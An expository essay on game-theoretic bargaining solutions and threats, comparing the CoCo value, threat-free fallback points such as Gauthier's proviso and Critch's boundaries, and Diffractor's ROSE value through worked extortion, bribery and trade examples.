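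In Chicken, an extra option can hurt the player who has it. If a driver's car came without a steering wheel, through no fault of hers, a sensible opponent swerves and she gets 5. If she has a wheel, he can insist that they toss a coin for who swerves, and her average drops to 2. The CoCo value with side payments is 2 for each driver in both cases. The driver who can't swerve gets no advantage because, under the formula, her opponent can still threaten to crash into her, so she has to pay him 3 to swerve.

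Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that monotonicity fails in ordinary games without binding agreements, but they argue that an arbitrator should want it. They imagine two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both or neither water it, each gets nothing. The CoCo value is 3 each, so one waters and the other pays her 2. If his sprinkler broke and the arbitrator let him keep his 5 while she watered for 1, he would do better than with a working sprinkler. Each neighbour would then want to be the first to break their own sprinkler.

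He might say he can walk away, because she will water the lawn anyway. But she can walk away too, after telling her gardener to water only if he pays her $4. Then she gets 5 and he gets 1. Kalai and Kalai think an arbitrator has to balance these competing commitments, and an even split does that.

They also admit that the CoCo value may be unnatural for another story with the same payoffs. If she owns the lawn and he only enjoys looking at it, it seems unfair for her to charge him when she waters her grass. The payoff table doesn't record who owns the lawn, so no formula that uses only the payoffs can treat the two stories differently. Baumann found the same difficulty in telling extortion from trade.

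People can gain by acquiring ways to do harm when a bargaining solution is monotonic, but giving up monotonicity may let them gain by destroying their own options, which is how a commitment race starts. Diffractor keeps the even split but would start it from a disagreement point that neither side picked just to frighten the other.

### Threats among many people

With three or more people, a threatener can play her victims off against each other. John Harsanyi extended Nash's theory to such cases in 1963, and Kohlberg and Neyman later found axioms and a simpler formula for his solution. Their axioms include efficiency, equal treatment of players in identical positions, and balanced threats. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), an earlier version of their paper, defines balanced threats as the requirement that everyone gets the same amount if no group can threaten the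 rest effectively.

We can apply the formula by imagining the players walking into a room in random order. When a player enters, we calculate the largest lead, in total money, that the people now in the room could guarantee over the people still outside. The player's value is the average of that lead over all possible orders.

For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys both Bob's and Carol's savings but costs her $500 to press. If Alice enters first, she can press it and lead by $9,500. If she enters second, she and the victim already there do better not to press it, since they then have $20,000 against $10,000, a lead of $10,000. If she enters last, nobody is left outside, so the lead is the full $30,000. The average lead is $16,500, which is $6,500 more than Alice's own savings, so she collects $3,250 from each victim.

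If she had a separate $500 button for each of them, she would collect $4,750 from each. With separate buttons, she could threaten to ruin Bob while sparing Carol if Carol sided with her, or the reverse.

Kohlberg and Neyman apply the formula to bribery. If an official can approve or reject each of many projects separately, her position is worth half the projects' combined profit. If she can only approve or reject them all together, it is worth about a quarter. If two officials must both approve, their positions are together worth about 42%. If either one's approval is enough, the total falls to about a twelfth, because builders refused by one can go to the other. Scarcity also helps an official, whose position is worth 90% of the profit from a licence if she has only one to give and nine equally profitable applicants.

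Penalties reduce these amounts even if nobody is ever punished. Suppose an official who rejects projects for no good reason can expect a punishment worth a fraction c of the lost output. Kohlberg and Neyman calculate that this multiplies her value by (1 − c)². If c is one half, the quarter she could otherwise get drops to about 6%.

An older solution, the value Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953 for games among many players, misses this effect because it starts from the most that each group can guarantee itself. In the button case, Alice can guarantee herself $10,000 and Bob can guarantee himself nothing, so Shapley's method gives her $15,000 no matter how much pressing the button would cost her. Shapley himself wrote that the method didn't distinguish threats that damage only the victim from threats that damage both sides. Harsanyi's version avoids this problem by using the difference between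 the two sides' payoffs, as Nash had done.

Roger Myerson's *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978) models a game in which every possible group chooses a joint threat, and a settlement function turns all those threats into a final division. A threat equilibrium is a set of threats that no group wants to change, given how the change would affect the division. When utility is transferable, two axioms determine a unique settlement function, which is closely related to the Shapley value.

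### Power and justice

One defence of these theories is that they describe what people would do if they could bind themselves. Game theorists usually ignore Alice's button because she would lose money by pressing it. Kohlberg and Neyman reply that even a threat nobody would want to carry out affects the result once people can negotiate and make side payments.

People may also refuse to follow a rule that ignores real power. If Alice can commit to pressing the button, and an arbitrator would leave her with the $10,000 she started with, she has no reason to go to the arbitrator. A commenter on Diffractor's post suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what would actually happen if talks failed, so that both sides prefer the settlement to walking away. This supports Alice's $4,750 only if she would press the button. If she wouldn't, each would still have $10,000, and Bob would owe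 her nothing. The commenter also noted that we rarely find out what would have happened in the conflicts we avoid.

Kalai and Kalai describe a procedure that either side can decline. Each side says whether it will take part and names the action it will take if the other declines. If Alice names pressing the button, Bob does best to take part, because he gets $5,250 instead of nothing. In another equilibrium, both decline and Alice doesn't press the button. If she expects Bob to decline whatever she does, naming that action would only cost her $500. Kalai and Kalai think ideas of fairness may determine which equilibrium people end up in. A refusal policy is also meant to bring about the second equilibrium, where Bob is $4,750 better off.

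In Nash's theory Bob has no way to get there. He can choose his own threat, but step 3 commits him to splitting the gains equally from whatever disagreement point results, even one Alice created to exploit him. Diffractor points out that Alice picks such a threat only because she knows Bob will split the surplus afterwards. If talks sometimes broke down anyway, she would start to regret her choice.

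The commenter answered that an agent who chooses a whole policy at once, as FDT and UDT agents do, can reasonably include a threat that would hurt the agent to carry out, since the threat improves its bargain and it rarely has to follow through. That explains why Alice might make the threat, but Bob can also choose a whole policy, and his could include refusing to bargain from a disagreement point like hers. The theory gives no reason why her policy should be fixed before his.

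Even if the CoCo value correctly predicted what Bob would pay, an arbitrator would still need a reason to award that amount. A government might use Kohlberg and Neyman's formula to estimate how much a corrupt official could extract from builders and set penalties accordingly, but it would be strange to conclude that the builders owe the official that money.

The philosopher John Rawls wrote that "to persons according to their threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice, in a passage quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025). He thought that free and equal people can reach a fair agreement only after the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time are removed. Social-contract theorists in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes could reply that if morality is an arrangement that benefits everyone, it may have to reflect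 bargaining power, because otherwise the strong would do better without it.

Against Alice, that reply again depends on the baseline, since Bob benefits from the settlement only compared with the button being pressed. Rawls's objection also covers much more than threats, since he wanted to exclude the influence of wealth, political power and native talent too. He was writing about the principles that govern a society's basic institutions. Applied to an ordinary sale, the same standard could remove the discount a buyer gets for being able to go to another shop.

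## Fallback points that leave threats out

Bob owes Alice $4,750 under the CoCo value because the even split starts from the outcome where the button is pressed. The simplest fix is to keep the even split but start it from a fallback without threats. People who want such a fallback disagree about what it should include.

### What each side would do anyway

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* suggests taking the fallback point from a Nash equilibrium without a deal, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own action. Pressing the button would cost Alice $500, so she doesn't press it. The fallback is then $10,000 each, which leaves no gain to split, so Bob pays nothing.

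The hot-dog vendors still get $440 and $240, because without a deal both would go to the beach for their own profit. The buyer who could gain $3 at another shop would go there, so she keeps her discount of $1.50. The result differs from the CoCo value when the best threat is something the threatener wouldn't otherwise do. The motive test also checks whether someone would otherwise do what they threaten.

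Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium, in which each side acts on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying it if the other obeys. In Chicken, Carol and Dave could toss a coin to decide who swerves. If Carol loses, she knows Dave is going straight, so she does best to swerve. Diffractor argues that people who can coordinate on a deal can presumably coordinate on a fallback too. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one, which isn't true of Nash equilibria.

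Either kind of equilibrium removes only the harm that Alice doesn't want to do. Suppose she has no button but can steal $3,000 from Bob, at a cost to herself of $500. Theft pays, so without a deal she would end up with $12,500 and Bob with $7,000. A deal saves the $500, which they split equally, so Bob pays her $2,750 not to rob him.

She can also turn a threat into an emergency. Before the talks, she starts a machine that will destroy Bob's savings unless she spends $500 to stop it. Once it is running, doing nothing is her best choice, so the fallback leaves her with $10,000 and Bob with nothing. He pays her $5,250, including the $500 to stop the machine.

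An equilibrium fallback can also remove legitimate pressure. Suppose a worker produces $200 a day for a firm that pays her $100, and she could make $60 elsewhere. If talks about a raise fail, she would rather keep working at $100 than strike. The fallback is therefore the old wage, and she gets no raise.

### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from a bargain between self-interested people, so he had to decide what they could bring to it. His "initial bargaining position" plays the same role as the state of nature in older social-contract theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejected Harsanyi's threat point as the starting position. He also rejected the economist James Buchanan's starting point, which is what people would do without cooperating and is close to Diffractor's fallback.

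Gauthier instead proposed a condition he called the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who acquire something leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under the proviso, nobody may improve their own position through interaction that leaves someone else worse off than no interaction at all. Bob would have his $10,000 if Alice weren't around, so that is his fallback whether she has a button, a talent for theft or a machine that is already running. The striking worker does better under this rule. Without any interaction she would make $60 and the firm would make nothing from her, so an even split of the $140 gain gives her a wage of $130.

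The slave owner's proposal also counts as a threat under the proviso, since without him there would be no beatings. Gauthier thought that rights over one's person and property followed from the proviso, so he didn't need to assume them. *Liberties, Not Rights* disputes this, arguing that his principles give people extensive liberty to use physical things but relatively few rights against interference.

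Failing to help someone doesn't violate the proviso. Suppose an accidental fire is about to destroy Bob's savings, and Alice can put it out at a cost of $500. Bob would lose the money if she didn't exist, so refusing to help doesn't worsen his position. An even split of the gain again means he pays her $5,250. This leaves her $4,750 ahead, the same amount she gained from the button under the CoCo value. Someone who thinks she has a duty to help would call that exploitation.

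The proviso also allows people to worsen another's position to avoid worsening their own. Say Smith's television gives him $300 worth of enjoyment and Jones $500 worth of misery. Smith would watch it if Jones didn't exist, so he may keep it on if they can't agree. Turning it off makes them $200 better off in total, and Jones pays Smith $400 to do it.

### Robbing first and bargaining later

The proviso protects Bob only if Alice respects it. Suppose she steals $3,000 from him every year, again at a cost to herself of $500, and then offers to stop for $2,750 a year. Bob is $250 a year better off if he accepts. If victims take such deals, the proviso doesn't remove the incentive to rob them.

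*24. Morals by Agreement (2009)* quotes Gauthier's reply, which speaks for someone in Bob's position: "[I] may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Bob might agree to the payments and then stop making them whenever he could get away with it. Alice makes $2,500 a year by stealing and $2,750 from the deal, so if making him pay costs her more than $250 a year, she does better by stealing.

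That removes the profit from the deal, but she still profits from stealing. To deter her, Bob must also withhold some other cooperation worth more than $2,500 a year to her, such as trade. Gauthier's rational people do this. They cooperate only on terms that are close to fair, measured from a starting point that meets the proviso. Gauthier called this disposition narrow compliance. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem with its definition, and Koons (1994) proposed an amendment in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*.

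Narrow compliance is a refusal policy, so it is open to the same kind of counter-commitment. If Bob refuses any deal that starts from the theft, Alice can refuse all others. Gauthier also made two concessions that weaken his reply. According to *24. Morals by Agreement*, he accepted that people will go along with an unfair deal if it is better than nothing, and that a party with much better technology may do better by coercing others than by cooperating with them. He concluded that the proviso applies only between equals. Only Alice has a button, so the proviso may not apply to her and Bob. The blog adds that a government has the same advantage over its citizens, so Gauthier's argument seems to make it rational for governments to coerce people in ways that individuals shouldn't.

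Gauthier later gave another reason to leave threats out, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He compared two pairs of farmers. In one pair, a farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest if she first helps with his. Once she has helped, he gains nothing more by keeping the promise and has to do the work, but he is still better off than if he had never made it. In the other pair, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops contributing. If she stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier concluded that a rational person would keep the promise but normally wouldn't carry out the threat, and so couldn't sincerely make it. He acknowledged that this undercut his earlier defence of deterrence.

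If he was right, a fallback between rational people should not include the pressed button. But he had considered only single threats. He then turned to policies, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. The comparison can come out differently for a policy. If Alice threatens ten people and nine of them pay, she makes $9,000 and spends $500 punishing the tenth. She is $8,500 better off than if she had never adopted the policy, even though the punishment itself gained her nothing.

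### Boundaries

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the payoff from walking away is fixed only if something protects it from what happens in the talks. Someone knows what no deal is worth to her if she can go home and get on with her life, but not if the other side can follow her home and hurt her. Critch suggests that boundaries, such as a person's skin, the walls of a house or a country's border, could define the fallback. Each side's fallback would then be what it can have by minding its own business, leaving out any interference across a boundary.

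He presents this as a research idea and doesn't give a formula. For the button and the theft it gives the same answer as the proviso, because both reach into Bob's domain. A strike doesn't cross the firm's boundary, since the worker is only withholding her own labour. Here is what each fallback implies for the examples so far, if the two sides then share the gain evenly:

| Payment | CoCo value | Equilibrium | Proviso | Boundaries |
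|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, to stop Alice pressing the button | $4,750 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bob, to stop Alice stealing $3,000 | $2,750 | $2,750 | $0 | $0 |
| Bob, to have the fire put out | $5,250 | $5,250 | $5,250 | $5,250 |
| Jones, to have the television off | $400 | $400 | $400 | $0 or $400 |
| The firm, as a daily raise | $30 | $0 | $30 | $30 |

The television case has two possible answers because the noise starts in Smith's home and ends in Jones's. If Jones's boundary keeps out noise, the fallback is silence and she owes Smith nothing. Law or custom may already have settled this between neighbours. Countries at war are often fighting over where the boundary is, so the rule has no agreed boundary to start from. They could choose whichever boundaries would work best for everyone, but they would have to bargain over that choice, and that bargain would need its own fallback.

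### Too many equilibria

An equilibrium fallback doesn't depend on anyone's rights or boundaries, but a situation can have many equilibria. Diffractor considers this one of two big problems with the proposal. Chicken has three Nash equilibria: Carol goes straight and Dave swerves, Dave goes straight and Carol swerves, or each swerves at random about 95% of the time. If side payments are possible, the even split gives Carol 5, −1 or 2, depending on which equilibrium is the fallback. Correlated equilibria, in which a weighted coin decides who swerves, can give her any value between 5 and −1. Choosing a fallback is then as hard as settling the original dispute.

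A commenter on Diffractor's post wondered whether the two sides could bargain over the fallback first, then over the fallback for that bargain, and so on, until the remaining differences were too small to argue about. That might work where each round narrows the range. It doesn't help Carol and Dave much, because the fallbacks they each prefer are already efficient, so neither can gain from a move between them unless the other loses.

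The button has the same problem if pressing it is free. Alice then has $10,000 whether or not she presses it, so both choices are equilibria. Bob owes her $5,000 if the fallback is that she presses it, and nothing if the fallback is that she doesn't.

Repeated dealings can even make extortion an equilibrium. Suppose Bob saves $10,000 every year and the button destroys one year's savings. He pays Alice $1,000 a year as long as she has punished every missed payment, but if she ever fails to punish one, he never pays again. After a missed payment, pressing the button costs her $500 and preserves an income of $1,000 a year, so she presses it unless she is very impatient. Bob would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000, so he pays. It is also an equilibrium for Bob never to pay and Alice never to press the button. Both equilibria meet Diffractor's condition, and Diffractor doesn't have a principled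 way to exclude the one with extortion.

Diffractor's other big problem is extending the rule to three or more people. Each person's fallback depends on whether the others would act together. Suppose a second seller has the same $5 item as the first. If the sellers compete, the buyer can get one for little more than $5 and gain nearly $8. If they act as one seller, she gains $4 from an even split. Diffractor lists both ways of modelling the others and doesn't choose between them.

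### A taste for pressing the button

Another commenter pointed out that an equilibrium fallback gives people a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Alice gets nothing because she doesn't want to press the button. Suppose she came to enjoy pressing it. If the enjoyment is worth $499 to her, pressing still leaves her $1 worse off, so she wouldn't do it and Bob owes her nothing. If it is worth $501, she would press it, and the disagreement point becomes (10,001, 0). Together they can have $20,000 if she doesn't press it, which is $9,999 more than at the disagreement point. They split that gain equally, so Bob pays her $5,000.50.

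| Value of the enjoyment to Alice | Bob pays, equilibrium fallback | Bob pays, CoCo value |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $4,750.00 |
| $499 | $0 | $4,999.50 |
| $501 | $5,000.50 | $5,000.50 |
| $1,000 | $5,250.00 | $5,250.00 |

A $2 change in taste therefore costs Bob about $5,000. Under the CoCo value, the same change costs him $1, but only because he was already paying for a threat Alice didn't want to carry out.

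She may not need to change her tastes. A friend could sign a contract to give her $501 if she presses the button, which has the same effect on her payoffs. The friend risks little, because Alice doesn't press it once Bob settles. Alice could also claim to enjoy pressing it. The commenter didn't consider the point about preferences a strong objection, because the scheme doesn't encourage people to report their preferences honestly anyway.

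Bob could insist on using the payoffs Alice had before they met, which would exclude the contract. But she might have cultivated a taste for ruining people years earlier, with future victims in mind. He could refuse to count tastes that people acquire for profit, but then he has to know why she has them. If she has always enjoyed ruining people, she is entitled to the $5,000 under an equilibrium fallback without any trickery.

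The proviso and boundaries both exclude the button, however much she enjoys it. But the proviso has a similar weakness when someone's ordinary behaviour bothers a neighbour. If television bores Smith enough that watching it leaves him $1 worse off, he wouldn't have it on in Jones's absence, and she owes him nothing. If he learns to like it just enough to be $1 better off, he may keep it on, and she has to pay him $250.50 to turn it off.

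## The ROSE value, a rule built to resist threats

Under an equilibrium fallback, Bob owes Alice about $5,000 as soon as she slightly prefers pressing the button to leaving it alone. In 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value (short for random-order surplus extraction), a rule under which Bob would owe about $1, because people are paid only for what they give up by not doing harm. The proposal appeared in a forum post, not a peer-reviewed paper, and Diffractor was unsure whether it was the right rule or only close to it. It was Diffractor's second attempt, after the equilibrium fallback put forward as an open question in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*.

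### When one side can only pay

In the simplest case, one player chooses what happens and the other can do nothing except offer money. The division is then:

actor's payoff = the most the actor could get without any payment

payer's payoff = the largest joint total − the actor's payoff

Alice has $10,000 if she leaves the button alone and $9,500 if she presses it. She therefore gets $10,000, and the rest of their $20,000 goes to Bob, who owes her nothing. If pressing the button gives her $501 worth of enjoyment, the most she can get on her own rises to $10,001, so he pays her $1. (Diffractor has the payer add a cent, so that the actor strictly prefers the deal. The figures here leave it out.)

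| Payment | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, to stop Alice pressing the button | $4,750 | $0 | $0 |
| The same, if pressing gives her $501 of enjoyment | $5,000.50 | $5,000.50 | $1 |
| Bob, to stop Alice stealing $3,000 | $2,750 | $2,750 | $2,500 |
| Bob, to have the fire put out | $5,250 | $5,250 | $500 |
| Jones, to have the television off | $400 | $400 | $300 |

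Under this rule, Alice also gains nothing by starting a destructive machine before the talks. Stopping it costs her $500, and Bob pays her exactly that, so she ends up with the $10,000 she would have had anyway. But she can still profit from theft. Robbing Bob makes her $2,500, and under the ROSE value he has to pay her that much to stop her.

### Why no other division fits

Diffractor shows that this is the only division that satisfies five axioms:

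- The two players get the largest total available.
- Each gets at least what they could secure without the other's agreement.
- Adding an option that duplicates an existing one changes nothing.
- The actor never loses by gaining another option.
- Giving the actor costless buttons that destroy either player's money changes nothing.

Diffractor rejected the fourth axiom for games in general, but it's more plausible when the other side can only pay. The fifth is included because Alice would have a reason to bring a gun to the talks if doing so made Bob pay more.

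The proof works by building up a game in stages. In the theft case, the ROSE value gives Alice $12,500 and Bob $7,500, and the steps are:

1. Give Alice only two options. She can leave Bob's money alone, so that both have $10,000, or she can press a special button that gives her $12,500 and Bob $7,500. She can secure $12,500 by herself, and Bob has at least $7,500 whatever she does. These amounts already add up to the $20,000 available, so no other division is possible.
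2. Add buttons that destroy any amount of either player's money. By the fifth axiom, the division stays the same.
3. Add the option of stealing, which leaves Alice with $12,500 and Bob with $7,000. She could already reach this outcome by pressing the special button and then destroying $500 of Bob's money, so the option is a duplicate.
4. Remove the special button and the destructive ones. Alice has lost options, so she can't end up with more than $12,500. But she can still secure that much by stealing, so she gets exactly $12,500 and Bob gets the rest.

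Alice is left with the options she had in the original game. A defender of the CoCo value would have to reject step 2, because the destructive buttons would have improved her position under that value.

### When both sides can act

Now suppose both players have choices, and one of them moves first. If the second player just does what suits her best in response, the first player may be able to gain by paying her to respond differently. He asks for the response that makes their joint total as large as possible, leaves her with what she would have got anyway, and keeps the remainder. The most he can keep in this way is his extractable surplus:

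X₁ = the maximum, over player 1's moves, of (best joint total after that move − the most player 2 could get after it).

X₂ is the same quantity for player 2. If M is the largest total they can reach together, the ROSE value is

½M + ½(X₁ − X₂) for player 1 and ½M − ½(X₁ − X₂) for player 2.

The CoCo value has the same form, but it compares how far each side could raise its payoff above the other's, whereas the ROSE value compares how much each could extract by going first.

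For example, if vendor 1 chooses first, he sets up his hot-dog stand at the beach. Vendor 2 could then make $100 at the beach or $80 at the airport, so he pays her $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If vendor 2 chooses first, she does best by taking the beach. Vendor 1 could then make $300 at the beach or $240 at the airport, so she pays him $60 to go to the airport and keeps $140. The most they can make together is $680, so the ROSE value is $560 for vendor 1 and $120 for vendor 2.

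Tossing a coin for the first turn gives the same averages. Whoever wins the toss gets their extractable surplus. The loser then proposes the best plan overall, guarantees the winner that amount, and keeps the rest. Vendor 1 gets $580 if he wins and $680 − $140 = $540 if he loses, which averages $560.

The ROSE value splits the gains less equally here than the CoCo value does. Compared with no agreement, the CoCo value gives each vendor an extra $140, while the ROSE value gives vendor 1 an extra $260 and vendor 2 only $20. Vendor 2 gets so little because moving to the airport costs her little, even though her move is worth a lot to vendor 1.

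Diffractor also connects the rule to partial acceptance of unfair terms. Each vendor thinks it would be fair to go first, and refuses to let the other get more than what would be left for whoever goes second. Vendor 1 therefore limits vendor 2 to $100, and vendor 2 limits vendor 1 to $540. This leaves $40 of the $680 unclaimed, and splitting it equally gives vendor 1 $560 and vendor 2 $120, as before.

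If the first player acts at random, the second sees only the odds, not the resulting choice. A guessing game shows why. Bob says heads or tails. Alice wins $1 from him if she says the same and loses $1 if she says the opposite, but she can also pass and win 50 cents. If the second player could see the first player's actual choice, Alice would win $1 by going second and 50 cents by going first, for an average of 75 cents. Bob would never accept this, because in an ordinary game he can hold her to 50 cents by choosing at random. He can still do that when she sees only his odds.

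In Chicken, the ROSE and CoCo values both give each driver 2. But if Carol's car has no steering wheel, the ROSE value gives her 5 and Dave −1, which Diffractor thinks is right if the car came that way. Unfortunately, the formula gives the same result if Carol threw the wheel away before the bargaining began. A player may gain overall by getting rid of an option, because extra options can hurt her when she goes second and never hurt her when she goes first.

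Diffractor assumes that the second player can't commit to a policy for responding, because allowing this would restart the regress of policies. There is also no fully satisfactory uniqueness proof for games in which both sides act. Diffractor later adapted the earlier argument to these games, but thought the axioms it needed weren't obvious enough.

### A button with a demand attached

The ROSE value stays the same if every player gets costless buttons for destroying other people's money. Diffractor explained in a comment that the buttons can differ in strength, so the result also holds when Alice's button is powerful and Bob's does nothing.

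The proof relies on each button doing the same damage whatever the victim does. Alice's button, for example, costs Bob $10,000 even if he has already paid her. Pressing such a button reduces the joint total by at least as much as it reduces the most Bob could get for himself. Alice can extract the difference between the joint total and Bob's maximum, so the damage doesn't help her.

Blackmail is usually different, because the victim can avoid the harm by paying. Suppose Alice can set the button to go off unless Bob pays her $1,000. Here is what she could extract if she had the first turn:

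| Alice's move | Best joint total | Most Bob could get | Alice can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Presses it | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |
| Sets it to go off unless he pays $1,000 | $20,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |

If Bob pays what Alice demands, the button destroys nothing, so the total stays the same. But her demand lowers the most Bob can get, and Alice takes the difference. If Bob goes first, he decides not to pay, and Alice then does best by leaving the button alone, so each keeps $10,000. Alice's average over the two orders is $10,500, so Bob pays her $500.

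If Alice demands D, for any D up to $10,000, she gains D/2. As her demand approaches $10,000, Bob's payment approaches $5,000, which is more than the $4,750 he would owe under the CoCo value. Unlike the CoCo value, the ROSE value does not depend on what pressing the button would cost Alice, because Bob always pays when she goes first. Even if pressing it would cost her $50,000, she would still collect almost $5,000, while under the CoCo value she would get nothing.

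Diffractor concedes that the rule resists only unconditional threats, but argues that conditional threats are less profitable than under the CoCo value, because the threatener is paid in proportion to what she would gain by carrying out the threat, not how much it would hurt the other player. If a new action would make Alice $10 better off and Bob $100 worse off, Bob can pay her $10 not to take it and end up $90 better off than if she had.

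That defence is weaker when the threatener demands money, because the most she can demand then depends on how much harm she threatens. Suppose the improved button would also destroy Bob's $40,000 car, which he could sell to raise money. Alice can now demand nearly $50,000 and collect nearly $25,000, so she again has a reason to build a more harmful button.

Bob can protect himself by making a demand of his own. If he can set his button to go off unless she pays him $2,000, the most he owes her drops from about $5,000 to about $4,000. But both of them then have a reason to spend money on weapons, as they did under the CoCo value.

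### Bread, wages and stolen gold

The ROSE value can also give honest people too little. One commenter described a baker who has made some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. He gets nothing by throwing it away, so under the rule she owes him one cent, however much she wants the bread.

The baker could phone her before he starts and say that the ingredients cost $1. If she is sure she'll want the bread, she will commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she'll want it, she might agree to pay $2.02 if she does. Either way, he makes an average profit of one cent.

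The same thing happens to a seller who can only hand over his item or keep it. He gets $5 instead of $9 for something worth $13 to the buyer. A worker who can only stay or leave gets $60 a day, the amount she could make elsewhere, although she produces $200 for the firm.

Diffractor gets the usual price of $9 by treating the sale as a bargaining problem, in which nothing happens unless both sides agree. The seller can then hold out for $13, just as the buyer can hold out for $5. In effect, the seller gains the option of keeping the item unless the buyer pays his price.

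Suppose the baker can also throw the bread away unless his customer, to whom it is worth $3, pays him $3. His ROSE value is then $1.50, half his demand, which is the same share that Alice gets. The formula treats the two demands alike because both make refusing worse for the other side without reducing the total that the two sides could have together. A rule that ignored every such demand would protect Bob, but the baker would get only his cent.

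Another commenter doubted that a rule should resist everything Diffractor describes as a threat. The commenter thought that if someone finds an action that makes them $10 better off, it is reasonable for others to pay them $10 not to take it. That principle fits the case of Smith giving up his television, but it would also entitle Alice to the profits of theft.

The commenter's other example is harder to dismiss. A woman can defend her gold against a burglar who could put it to better use. Suppose the gold is worth $1,000 to her and $1,500 to him, and he would lose $200 if she fought him off. Under the ROSE value, she hands it over and he pays her $1,000. Her defence is a conditional threat, because it hurts him only if he tries to steal. If the rule ignored that threat, he could take the gold and owe her nothing.

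### The bomb in the group house

Diffractor first tried to extend the rule to larger groups by reusing the CoCo value's random-order method, with each coalition bargaining against everyone outside it. An example with a bomb shows that this method can give someone less than they could secure alone.

Suppose ten people share a house with a bomb that will destroy it unless somebody puts a dollar in. The bomb counts as a player. Before any payment, it gets nothing if it explodes and loses $1 if it doesn't. A coalition that contains the bomb has to make up for that lost dollar, so the bomb makes the coalition $1 worse off by joining, unless it joins first or last, when it costs them nothing. Nine of the eleven possible positions are in between, so the bomb's value is −9/11, or about −$0.82. This means it receives only about 18 cents of the dollar it needs, so it explodes.

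The final version of the ROSE value drops the two coalitions and puts all the players in a random order. The first player gets what she could extract if the others each looked after their own interests in turn. Each later player joins those before him and gets whatever he adds to what the group can extract. A player's ROSE value is the average of what that player gets over all the orders.

Diffractor proves that this gives each player at least what they could secure alone and at most their best possible payoff in the game without side payments. Both limits are zero for the bomb, so it receives $0. Identical players get equal amounts, the amounts add up to the largest total available, and adding a bystander with no choices and nothing at stake doesn't affect anyone else.

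The upper limit also explains the baker's trouble. A person can't get more than the best outcome they could have had without being paid, however much their work benefits others. Diffractor admitted not quite knowing how to interpret this.

Calculating the values could take a long time. Eleven players have almost 40 million possible orders. Diffractor suggests averaging over a random sample of them, but leaves open whether even one order's result can be calculated efficiently.

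### Bargaining without money

If the players can't pay each other, the rule converts their payoffs into an imaginary currency, with a separate exchange rate for each player. An outcome is a ROSE solution if, at some set of exchange rates, it has the largest total value and gives every player their ROSE value.

Suppose Carol and Dave are planning a holiday together. They can also choose between places by lottery.

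| | Carol | Dave |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 2 |
| Lake | 8 | 8 |
| Seaside | 2 | 10 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Diffractor compares ROSE solutions with a coin toss in which the winner chooses any outcome that the loser prefers to walking away. Here the outcome would be the mountains or the seaside, for an average of 6 each. Every ROSE solution gives both sides at least as much as they would average from the coin toss, and Diffractor recommends comparing real deals with it as an easy check.

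The lake passes the check easily, and Nash's rule selects it too. Now suppose Dave's payoff from having no holiday drops to −1,000. Nash's rule then selects the mountains, where Carol gets 10 and Dave gets 2. The lake is still a ROSE solution, so Carol gains nothing by making a failure to agree worse for Dave. In Diffractor's version of this example, someone is eaten by sharks if the talks fail.

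Under the ROSE value, the disagreement point matters only because it limits what the other side can ask for. If staying at home were worth 5 to Dave, he would turn down the mountains. Carol could then ask for at most 9, from an even chance of the mountains or the lake.

Besides the lake, there are two other solutions at exchange rates that give weight to both players. In one, they go to the mountains with a probability of one in three and otherwise to the lake, which gives Carol about 8.7 and Dave 6. The other replaces the mountains with the seaside, which gives Carol 6 and Dave about 8.7. Carol and Dave still have to bargain over which solution to use.

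Diffractor suggests applying the rule again, this time to the choice between the solutions. This works in the holiday example. Each person's worst solution gives that person 6 in the first round, about 7.3 in the second and about 7.8 in the third, so the solutions converge on the lake. If the talks fail at any stage, they can fall back on what the previous round guaranteed them. Harsanyi had proposed the same remedy for a similar problem with his own theory.

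Diffractor hasn't proved that this works in general, and was unsure how to set the disagreement points when there are more than two players. One reviewer thought the same solutions might survive every round. A commenter asked what would stop an obstinate player from threatening to wreck everything over the last small difference. Diffractor answered that the others can't prevent this, but they can make sure he doesn't gain by it.

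It's also possible that some games without money have no ROSE solution. Diffractor proved that solutions exist for a wide class of similar rules, but the ROSE value doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions. The condition requires that a player whose own payoffs carry no weight still receive something if he can benefit others. Under the ROSE value, others give him only enough to make him willing to help, which is nothing when his payoffs carry no weight. Diffractor hoped that most of the proof could be saved.

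### The unpublished successor

In the 2022 post, Diffractor asked for a variant that handles conditional threats better, or a proof that none can exist. In a later comment, Diffractor announced a candidate that seemed to resist them, then found that it didn't. Diffractor edited the comment to say that a second, more natural candidate provably does resist them, though a lot of work remained. Judging by their titles, Diffractor's later posts are about robust optimisation and updateless decision theory, and none appears to present this rule. Without a published definition or proof, other people can't check the claim.

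*Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) sketches two variants of the ROSE value. One takes a weighted average over sequences in which a player can have several turns, but ProgramCrafter didn't know how to choose the weights. In the other, part of any payment is lost in transfer. Neither variant is aimed at conditional threats, and nobody answered ProgramCrafter's request for related work.

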